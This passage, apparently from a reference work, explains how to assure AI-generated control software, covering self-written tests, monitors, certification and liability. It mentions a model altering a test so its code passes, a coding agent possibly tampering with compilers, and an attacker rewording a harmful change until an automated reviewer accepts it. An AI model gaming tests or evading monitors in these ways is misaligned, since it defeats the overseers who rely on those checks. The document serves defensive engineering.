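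Suppose a user asks for a valve that opens "at 50 cm or less", and the model writes a rule that opens it only below 50 cm. The user then asks the same model for tests, and the model, with its own code in view, writes one that expects the valve to be closed at exactly 50 cm. The program passes this test even though both contradict the user's request.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models. Each model solved short programming problems, and the researchers kept wrong solutions that ran without crashing and passed at least half of the reference tests. The same model then wrote new tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a fresh one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

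Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. Line coverage didn't reveal this difference, because both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average. Asking a model to check its own tests produced more tests but didn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests this way instead of 4,374, and they still detected fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone.

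The study used mostly small, cheap models and faults chosen to be hard to find, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but all five models showed the effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counts individual tests instead of faults and supports the same conclusion. When models were given faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

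Writing the tests first, in a separate session, is therefore an improvement that takes little extra work, but it still left about three-quarters of the faults undetected. A model may also misread the same request twice. If the tank has sloping sides and the model takes "half full" to mean half the height, or 50 cm, it may use that figure in both the rule and the tests, even in separate sessions. To catch this, someone has to compare the program with something that didn't come from the model, such as a measurement of how much water the tank holds at 50 cm.

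### Faults that reading the source can't reveal

A deliberately hidden fault is harder to find than an accidental one. The 3/n rule gives little protection, because whoever hides the fault can make it appear only in a situation that the tests don't include. Reading the source code can also fail to reveal the fault, though it seems like a better defence than testing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of Unix, explains why.

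People read the source code, but the computer runs machine instructions that a compiler produced from it. A compiler that someone has tampered with can add a fault to a program whose source is clean. Inspecting the compiler's source may not reveal the tampering, because an earlier compiler produced the compiler too. If someone tampered with the earlier one, it can pass the fault on without leaving a trace in the new compiler's source.

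*Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson confirmed he had actually planted a backdoored compiler inside his own organisation. Someone discovered it only because a bug made the compiler file grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" makes untrusted code safe. Thompson added that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into the hardware.

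This argument shows that such a fault is possible, not that any language model has planted one. The possibility matters for generated controllers because a coding agent may also be able to change the compiler or the software libraries. An engineer could then read every line of the tank's rule, find nothing wrong and still install a faulty program. A proof about the source code would miss the fault too. To reduce the risk, the engineer can build the release on a computer that the agent can't change, using tools from a trusted source, and run the final tests on the exact file that goes onto the chip.

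## Human oversight before and after release

When a model is in the loop, a person can supervise its actions and, in a slow system, approve each one. The water tank is already too fast for that, so a supervisor would watch the level and step in if something looked wrong. With a frozen program, most of the oversight happens before release. A reviewer approves the rule once, and the approval covers every decision the rule makes until the next version.

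Each approval therefore matters more. A bad command that a supervisor lets through leaves the valve in the wrong position for a second, but if a reviewer overlooks a rule that opens the valve above 50 cm instead of below it, every tank with that rule has the same fault. However, the reviewer can take as long as necessary.

### What a reviewer can check

| Material | In the water tank | A problem the reviewer might find |
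|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "Keep the level between 40 and 60 cm" | Nobody specified what to do if the sensor breaks |
| Code | The 50 cm rule | One line has no connection to any requirement |
| Test evidence | Results from 3,000 simulated days | None of the days had a burst pipe |
| Record of the model's work | Prompts, model version, drafts and failed tests | The model changed a test so that its program would pass |

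These materials are most useful when they refer to one another. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at AUMOVIO, a supplier of car electronics and software. In one example, a requirement says that engine speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The comment above the function and the line that checks the limits both cite the requirement's ID number, so a reviewer can go from the requirement to the code and back. Zinovyeva and colleagues also recommend logging the prompts, the model's identity and the reports from checking tools.

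It also helps to decide in advance what happens if the evidence falls short. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, split into 17 units of work. An AI-written program that drew the part passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Later, some of the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate. The calculation divides the part into small pieces, and its results should change less and less as the pieces get smaller. The rules required evidence of accuracy, so the stresses didn't count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer.

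### Too much code, and nobody who wrote it

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines in ten minutes and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. The reviewer needs five hours to read those lines, so it would take 30 reviewers to keep up with one agent.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, cars, defence and banking for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They heard that, especially in business software, people have to do the checking and the work is growing faster than they can handle. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI now writes 22% of the production code. The development lead there described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most of the output is right but, without reliable checks, nobody knows which part is wrong.

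Unfamiliar code is also slower to judge. An engineer who wrote the tank's rule knows why it switches at 50 cm, but a reviewer of generated code has to work out the reason, and there may not be one. One interviewee worried about hidden bugs in large amounts of code that seems to work but nobody can validate. Another, at a bank, feared that employees who leave the thinking to AI will lose the skill to criticise its output. These are opinions from a small sample, and the study didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed.

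A signature alone is therefore weak evidence. Tan cites research showing that people, including experts, rely too much on automated advice, and that training alone doesn't prevent this. In one cited study, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Automatic scores can mislead a reviewer too. Zinovyeva and colleagues used simple text-matching checkers to count violations of coding rules in 822 functions. They compared AUMOVIO's production code with code from several models. The table shows one of these models, Qwen3 32B, an open model that received the rules in its prompt.

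| Average violations per function | Qwen3 32B | Human production code |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding rules | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| C, architecture rules | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| C++, coding rules | 1.73 | 0.84 |
| C++, architecture rules | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In C, the model's code scores better than the engineers' code, but much of the gap probably comes from checks that the engineers left out on purpose. In the tank, code that reads the sensor might already reject any value outside 0 to 100 cm, so an engineer wouldn't repeat the check in the valve's rule. A pattern checker detects only that the check is missing. The model adds such checks everywhere, which improves its score and takes up space on a small chip but doesn't necessarily make the program safer. Zinovyeva and colleagues didn't test whether any of the generated functions worked.

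Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. They were less impressed than one would expect from the scores. One said its code always conformed to the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

The assistant had separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code, so a developer could run the checks directly instead of relying on the agent to run them. The verifying tool got four of the ten votes for most-used tool and the others got three each, a difference too small to be meaningful. Developers also used the verifying tool on code that people had written.

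### Separate sources for code and safeguards

Bosch and colleagues interviewed a telecoms architect who advised using separate AI systems for the code and its safeguards if AI writes both. The reason is the same one long given for not letting programmers test their own work: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." The experiments on tests that repeat the code's mistake support this advice.

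It is less clear how separate the systems need to be. A different model is better than a new conversation with the same one, though the advantage may be smaller than one would hope. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, even between large models from different companies.

Suppose 5 of every 100 generated programs have a serious fault, and a second model that checks them normally misses one fault in five. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, one faulty program gets through. But if the second model tends to misread the same requirements as the first and misses four of the five faults, four get through. A safeguard that doesn't come from a language model, such as a float switch or a limit that an engineer calculated, is less likely to share the mistake.

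### Planning a drive on Mars

People have to check a Mars rover's instructions in advance, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover and nobody can steer it live. Planners instead send a list of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude received overhead images and information from years of earlier drives. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the plan through a simulation of the rover. NASA reports that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending any commands, a figure that reflects the simulation's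 detail rather than the number of separate tests.

The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one point it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Sand had permanently trapped an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009. Claude had seen only overhead images, but the drivers also had pictures from the ground that showed the ripples more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Asking Claude to check its work again wouldn't have supplied the missing pictures.

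Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The rover's own navigation software steered it around obstacles between waypoints, and Claude was not involved during the drives.

This is a good example of approval before action, but the plan was easy to review. Reviewers had to check a few hundred metres of route, on terrain they could look at, for a plan the rover would use once. A program meant to steer a rover for years would have to cope with terrain that no reviewer had seen.

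### Logs and stop controls

After release, people can still find out what a program did from its log. The tank's log should record the time, the sensor reading, the command and the program version. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that rover planners use data from a finished drive to see why the rover chose one path over the others. Logs can help people prevent an accident from happening again, although they can't prevent the first one.

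A stop control can limit damage as it happens. One of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees described a $5 million underwater vehicle whose engineers had given it more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later test it went off course after the third obstacle, which triggered its kill switch. The switch worked, but the engineers would not have needed it if they had repeated the controlled tests before release.

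If a person has to press the button, that person must notice the problem in time. One supervisor might manage this for one tank, but hardly for a thousand. The crew-planning lead similarly said that an airline recovering from a disruption learns within seconds whether a plan works, but takes weeks to learn whether a monthly schedule does. When systems are fast or numerous, software has to monitor them.

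### The Simplex arrangement

The classic runtime monitor with a safe fallback is Simplex, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it is in use. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that gives control to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible.

For the tank, suppose again that an open valve adds 3 cm of water per step and people draw between 0 and 2 cm. The model's program proposes a command, and the monitor applies one rule:

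*If the level is above 97 cm, close the valve. Otherwise do what the program proposes.*

The water can no longer go over the 100 cm wall. At 97 cm or below, one step adds at most 3 cm. Above 97 cm the valve is closed, so the level can't rise. This holds for any program, whether it is the 50 cm rule, a trained network or something a saboteur wrote.

This rule doesn't stop the tank from running dry. A second rule that opens the valve whenever the level is below 12 cm would keep at least 10 cm in the tank, because people draw at most 2 cm in a step.

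The monitor also has to act early, because the unverified controller might not brake in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to start braking if an obstacle is less than 42 metres away, even if the controller was about to brake anyway.

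### When the monitor can carry the safety argument

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a safety argument can ignore whatever proposes the actions, which they call the generator. They begin with a common design that fails. A monitor tests each proposed action and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe one. If the generator may try again after every rejection, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through after k unsafe proposals is

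1 − 0.95^k

That is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after 50. The generator doesn't have to be malicious, since trying again is how many planners normally work. (If the monitor always makes the same error on every proposal, trying again makes no difference.)

The tank's frozen program makes only one proposal per step. But a coding agent retries constantly during design, and the same arithmetic applies to any check that sometimes lets a bad program through. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker kept rewording the description of a harmful code change until an automated reviewer accepted it. The attack worked in every case tested.

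Wan and colleagues' solution is for the monitor to work out the whole set of safe actions without relying on the generator's proposals. At 98 cm, the tank's set contains only "close", and at 60 cm it contains both commands. If the set contains no unsafe action, no number of retries can get one through. The safety argument then needs two more things:

- The generator must have no other way to control the machine. If the program can send commands straight to the valve, the monitor is useless. A rule that skips the check when the generator reports high confidence has the same effect.
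- Engineers must have shown in advance that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might use it.

Under these conditions, the chance that the system breaks its safety requirement during a run is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever lies outside the monitor's estimated range. Σε is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the monitor miscalculates the safe set, and η is the chance that the engineers' advance argument fails. If the monitor calculates the set by a fixed and correct procedure, Σε is zero. If Γ is then 1 in 1,000 and η is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 11 in 10,000, whichever generator is in use.

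Simplex is a special case with one proposal per step and a monitor that knows the exact state, so only η remains. In practice, the owner can replace or repair the generated program without redoing this part of the safety argument. A bad program makes the system less useful because the fallback takes over more often, but it doesn't raise the bound.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can do with poor information. Suppose the tank's sensor might be stuck at 50 cm. The monitor sees the same reading whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. For any monitor,

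α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that it allows something unsafe when the tank is full, β is the chance that it refuses to open the valve when the tank is half full, and δ measures how well the available readings tell the two situations apart, from 0 to 1. With only the stuck sensor, δ is 0. A monitor that makes the first mistake at most 1% of the time must then refuse to open the valve at least 99% of the time when opening it would be fine. Suppose the engineer adds a float switch that trips in 95% of full tanks and never in half-full ones. This raises δ to 0.95, and the two error rates can then add up to as little as 5%.

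These are mathematical results, and Wan and colleagues didn't test them on a machine. The results cover a single monitor and assume that someone can define the safe actions. That takes a line or two for a tank, but for a household robot, "don't damage anything valuable" is much harder to turn into a set of allowed movements. The telecoms architect's advice also applies here, because if the same agent wrote both the program and the monitor, the safety argument still depends on that agent.

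### What the model's provider can still do

The company that runs a language model can also act as an overseer, but its powers depend on where the model is used. The table assumes that the model runs on the provider's computers.

| The provider's power | While the model designs the program | With the model in the loop | Once the exported program runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe requests | Sees the design request, if its contract allows | Sees the requests behind the actions, if its contract allows | Sees nothing |
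| Update safeguards | Affects later designs | Affects later actions | No effect |
| Withdraw access | Stops further design and repair | Cuts off the model's decisions | The program keeps running |

The last column is mostly good news for an ordinary customer, because the tank keeps working if the provider raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But if the provider discovers that one version of its model often wrote faulty valve code, it can't correct the programs already in use. Their owners have to find and fix them, which is much easier if they recorded which model wrote each one.

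The last column also matters for misuse. A provider can cut off a customer who uses a live model for something forbidden, but if the customer runs an exported program instead, the provider can intervene only while the customer is using the model to design or repair that program.

### OpenAI's cloud-only argument

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War (the US government's current name for the Department of Defense) with models for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes part of the contract and lists three uses that OpenAI rules out, one of which is directing autonomous weapons.

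OpenAI's main technical safeguard is keeping the models in the cloud, where it runs its own safety systems. OpenAI argues that this deployment can't power fully autonomous weapons because "this would require edge deployment", meaning a model on the device itself. An enemy might cut the connection to the cloud, so a weapon that has to act alone can't depend on it.

Some critics doubt that the line between cloud and device is clear. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Anthropic, which had failed to reach its own deal with the Department, rejects the distinction because battlefield networks can link drones to data centres. It also cites *The Verge*, whose source said a cloud model could do most of the work leading up to an attack even if a small program on the drone makes the final decision.

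Even if the connection is cut permanently, keeping a model in the cloud doesn't by itself keep its work out of a weapon, because the model can help write software that then runs on the device without it. OpenAI's argument shows at most that its model can't make a weapon's decisions in the field. It doesn't rule out that the model designed the part that does. The frozen programs for games and robots show that a model can design software this way in general, but none of those experiments involved weapons, and many of the programs failed when conditions changed. There is no public evidence that anyone has used OpenAI's models to design weapons software that runs without them.

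OpenAI could give three replies based on the published terms. One is that the contract forbids the use, wherever the model runs. The Department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. But a model that wrote a weapon's software months earlier isn't obviously directing the weapon. The ban also applies only where another rule requires human control, and as Transformer notes, the Department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

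According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), Anthropic reportedly wanted assurances against the "development or deployment" of autonomous weapons without suitable human control. That wording would have dealt with the objection more directly, since "development" would seem to cover writing the software.

Monitoring is a better reply, because every design request has to pass through OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests) and says that its own security-cleared staff will be involved. The classifiers and staff could catch an explicit request for weapon software, but they would find it harder to recognise a request for one harmless-looking component, because code that keeps a camera on a moving object could equally be for a rescue drone. *The Verge*'s source, as quoted by Transformer, also claimed that the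 classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block a use that the government considers legal. If OpenAI finds a violation later, it can end the contract, but that wouldn't remove a program already on a device.

The third reply is that the contract, citing Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. Of the three safeguards, only this one could apply to the finished program. It would be odd if a weapon were exempt from testing because a model had written its code instead of running it, though one could argue that a program without any AI in it isn't a "use of AI". The bigger limitation is that the tests are meant to show that a system performs as intended, so a weapon intended to choose its targets without a person could pass them.

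The published text doesn't specify whether "the AI System" includes code that the system has written, or whether the classifiers screen for weapon design as well as weapon control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. However, the published clause gives a date only for the directive cited for testing, not in the sentence about human control. The wording OpenAI added on 2 March concerned surveillance and didn't change the weapons clause.

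The full contract might answer these questions, but it wasn't public in March, when an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) discussed it. In September, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had released a contract document in response to a records request and then disowned it. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI gave the outlet the full contract.

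## Certification and legal responsibility

In aviation, a regulator has to accept the evidence that a program is safe before a company can put it into service. Software for civil aircraft normally follows the industry standard DO-178C, and a companion standard, DO-330, covers development tools. In its guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts both as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules.

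DO-178C gives each program a level based on how bad the consequences of its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software must meet 26. Many require engineers to check something, such as whether the code meets its requirements.

### When a development tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is formal evidence that a development tool can be trusted. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. A company can therefore write code with almost any tool, as long as it then does all the normal checks.

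Suppose a language model writes the 50 cm rule for an airliner's drinking-water tank. An overflow could reach electrical equipment, so the safety assessment puts the software at Level C.

With full independent verification, an engineer who had no part in writing the rule compares it with the requirements. The tests cover every requirement, including what to do if the sensor breaks, and run every line of the code. The model wrote the rule but didn't replace any of the checks, so it doesn't need qualification.

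If the company skips the review and most of the tests because the model is usually right, a mistake by the model could go straight into the aircraft, so the model needs qualification. The required tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5 (the lightest), depends on the software's level and what the tool does.

| Software level | Tool writes part of the program | Tool checks the program, and engineers skip other steps as a result | Tool only checks the program |
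|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For the unchecked tank rule, the model would have to reach TQL-3. The company would need documented requirements for the model itself, a description of its design, and tests showing that it meets those requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a network with billions of weights that gives different answers to the same prompt. The previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify.

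A checker is much easier to qualify. A tool that proves the water stays between 48 and 53 cm can miss a mistake but can't add one to the program, so at Level C it needs only TQL-5. The reactor-protection software described at the start of this reference similarly pairs its code generator with a separate checker. Pairing an unqualified model with a qualified checker is probably the most practical way to reduce manual checking, though the checker can replace only the steps it performs.

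### How the automotive method differs

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a company first assesses whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or fail to reveal one. If it could, the company then assesses how confident it is that it would prevent or detect the error.

| Confidence that the company would prevent or detect an error | If the tool can't affect safety | If the tool can affect safety |
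|---|---|---|
| High | No qualification | No qualification |
| Medium | No qualification | Qualification needed |
| Low | No qualification | Qualification needed, with stricter methods |

If the tank were in a campervan, where an overflow could reach the battery, the model could clearly affect safety. With a full independent review and tests, the company could argue for high confidence and avoid qualifying the model. If someone only glanced at the code, confidence would be low and the model would need qualification.

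The hard part is justifying "high", which ISO 26262 doesn't define as a percentage. A company couldn't justify it with tests written by the same model. In the experiment described earlier, such tests missed about three-quarters of the faults, even when the model hadn't seen the code.

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool:

- a record of successful use
- an evaluation of how its maker developed it
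- direct validation of the tool
- evidence that its maker followed a safety standard

A record of use counts only for the version it covers, so it would no longer count once the provider replaced the model. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard favours the last two methods.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) proposes a similar classification for language models in safety-critical engineering, based on how independently the model works, how much its output matters, and how easily people can inspect that output. The tank rule is easy to inspect because it is one line long.

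The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

### What EASA and the FAA have decided so far

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA wrote that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). A company that relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the DO-178C principle to AI, so the answers for the two versions of the airliner's tank stay the same. However, the paper is for discussion and isn't binding.

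EASA's formal rulemaking is mostly about AI that runs in aircraft and other aviation systems, not AI that helps design them. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to the agency's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when Ryan (2026) reported on the proposal in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

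In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with no person present. Both additions matter for a small network trained to run a machine alone.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) holds companies responsible for their products and for showing that they comply, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". A company therefore can't defend a faulty valve rule by saying that a model wrote it.

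The FAA is also interested in using language models to improve safety. It gave high priority to research on using them for software development, testing and tracing requirements, because they might do some of this work more dependably than people do by hand. But it warned that the models can invent material or miss some of the criteria.

The roadmap listed two planned policy documents, with drafts due by the end of 2024. One would tell applicants to disclose early any use of AI in their systems or in writing their documents. The other would list points to consider when using machine learning to develop airborne systems. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, but it wouldn't show a policy already finalised. *BWB and AI*, a 2026 blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, claims that no FAA rule or advisory circular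 covers AI-based aircraft design. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's employees and contractors, and had a cancellation date of March 2026.

For now, a US applicant has a general principle and can discuss a specific project with the FAA. According to its roadmap, the FAA plans to build experience through papers written for individual projects, while EASA is drafting general rules first.

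### Why a program is easier to certify than a network

If the language model writes ordinary code, engineers can trace each line to a requirement, and the existing standards apply. But if it helps train a neural network, nobody can trace the network's thousands of weights to the aircraft's requirements, according to the FAA, which considers its existing software guidance inadequate for such networks.

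The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A frozen tank network would count as learned, so engineers could assess each version before release, as they would a program. In 2024, the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning systems a lower priority.

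A standard for airborne machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is also close to completion, with publication planned for the end of 2026 according to ELISA's slides. In draft slides, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are developing the standard, limited the first issue to supervised learning that doesn't adapt in service, and to software up to Level C. A tank network trained by reinforcement learning would be outside that scope at any level, while the 50 cm rule could follow DO-178C even at Level A.

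Both kinds of artefact need new evidence after a repair. EASA's software guidance describes analysing what each change affects, including a move to a new version of a tool. If a newer model rewrites the tank rule, engineers therefore have to work out which parts of the program the new rule could have affected and verify those again.

### Is the finished program an "AI system"?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one that wrote the tank rule. Its other duties apply only to "AI systems". Whether the finished rule is one depends on the Act's definition, which the European Commission explains in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (adopted July 2025).

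The definition has seven elements, and the tank's controller easily meets most of them. It runs on a machine, works without a person, has an objective, and makes decisions that affect a physical tank. It doesn't adapt after release, but the definition doesn't require it to. The remaining question is whether the controller "infers" how to generate its outputs.

There is a good textual case that the controller counts as an AI system under the Act. Recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". If the engineer asked for a half-full tank and the model chose the 50 cm threshold, the engineer did not define the rule alone. It also doesn't seem to matter that the finished rule only compares two numbers. The guidelines divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and paragraph 10 allows an element of the definition to be present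 in only one of them. Paragraph 29 links the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs to the building phase, when the model chose the threshold.

Paragraph 46 excludes basic data processing, but only if there is no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. A language model that works out a rule, tests it and revises it is arguably reasoning. Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that applies predefined rules without learning from data. This exclusion fits the 50 cm rule quite well, but not a cache rule that a search picked from 500 candidates because it scored best on recorded traffic.

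The case against counting the controller as AI starts with the definition, which describes a system that infers. Here the language model did the inferring, and it isn't part of the controller. The guidelines count a spam filter as AI even though it doesn't contain its training software, but its weights come directly from learning on data, which is one of the techniques that Recital 12 lists. Turning an engineer's sentence into a rule isn't clearly on that list, although the guidelines do include "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques.

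Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, but it doesn't follow that every system based on other rules is AI.

The best argument against coverage is that a person and a model could write the same file. Paragraph 61 bases the decision on a system's architecture and functionality, which would be identical in both cases. If only the model's version counted as an AI system, an inspector couldn't tell which law applied by examining the controller, and two neighbours with the same valve and the same code could have different legal protection.

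The answer probably varies with how much the model and the data contributed:

| How the controller came about | Is it likely to be an AI system? |
|---|---|
| An engineer specifies "open below 50 cm" and the model writes it as code | Probably not, because a person defined the rule |
| The engineer asks for a half-full tank and the model chooses the threshold | Unclear |
| A search keeps the best of 1,000 rules on recorded water use | Unclear, with a stronger case for coverage |
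| Reinforcement learning trains a small network | Almost certainly, since the guidelines list this technique |

The argument against coverage seems stronger for the one-line rule that a person has read and adopted, because treating identical programs differently would do little for safety. But the words "at any stage" in paragraph 46 are hard to reconcile with that view. The guidelines don't address code written by a language model and aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

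The uncertainty extends beyond generated code. In *EU*, a commentary on the February 2025 version of the guidelines, the law firm Linklaters argued that no clear line separates a very complex program from AI. It also found the term "logic-based" unhelpful, since all computer programs use logic. The July text still relies on that term.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a system legally counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act makes very little difference in most cases. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act, and Linklaters calls the question "largely academic" outside the few heavily regulated uses.

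The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI meant as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The valve rule for a single building is unlikely to qualify. But if a water company used a model-written program to keep its reservoirs from overflowing, whether the program needed the documentation, logging, risk management and human oversight that the Act requires could depend on the definition. The recitals describe safety components as parts that protect a system but aren't needed for it to function, so a simple monitor that closes the valve above 97 cm is more likely to count as one than the rule that runs the tank all day.

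For aircraft, the EU AI Act applies mainly through aviation law, and EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to reflect the Act's high-risk requirements. A model-written rule that counted as AI might therefore have to meet EASA's AI requirements as well as the usual software standards.

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so it isn't safe to plan around the original dates.

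### One overflow and four parties

Responsibility for damage depends much less on whether the program counts as AI. Suppose a rooftop tank overflows and ruins the furniture in the flat below. As in the earlier example, the sensor had begun to read 60 cm too low, and the program accepted impossible readings below zero. Four parties had a part in this:

- The model provider runs the language model that wrote the rule.
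- The developer, a software company, prompted the model, tested the rule and sold it as a component.
- The manufacturer built the rule into a tank controller and sold it under its own name.
- The operator, which manages the building, ignored two reminders to test the sensor.

The language model can't be responsible. The FAA says that in aviation, AI "is not accountable for anything", and that the designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. It adds that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves from the person operating the machine to the designer.

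The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a chip or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A resident whose furniture is ruined doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

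**The manufacturer** is the easiest party to hold liable. People can reasonably expect a tank controller to cope with a broken sensor, and a float switch or one more line of code would have prevented the flood. The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale couldn't have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. It wouldn't help here, because engineers have long known that sensors fail. EASA's software guidance, for example, recommends identifying foreseeable sources of error and including protection against them in the requirements.

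The developer can also be liable, because the directive covers makers of defective components, including software. The resident can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can then divide the cost. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the manufacturer's design or instructions. For example, if the manufacturer specified that the controller would reject impossible readings before they reached the rule, the manufacturer alone may be at fault.

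**The model provider** is harder to hold liable. Its coding service is software and therefore a product, but the service wasn't built into the tank or connected to it. The model's output was part of the tank, but under the directive's recitals "mere source code" isn't a product. The resident could argue that the coding service was defective, but the provider would reply that it had told customers to review the code and that the developer's decision to release it was the real cause. The developer might have a claim under its contract with the provider, if the contract covers code the model wrote (the published terms of OpenAI's military agreement leave that question open). Courts haven't yet settled how the new directive applies to this arrangement.

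The operator isn't liable under the directive just for running the tank, but it may be liable under national law for ignoring the reminders. Its carelessness wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the resident. If the operator has a coding agent rewrite the rule, it could become liable as a manufacturer itself, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer.

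Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. If the flat were a company's office, the company would have to rely on a contract or prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The same flood in the United States

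The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the rules differ between states. A tank controller, including the program inside it, is clearly a product. Courts have been less consistent about whether software sold on its own is one. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead, but this was an early ruling in one case.

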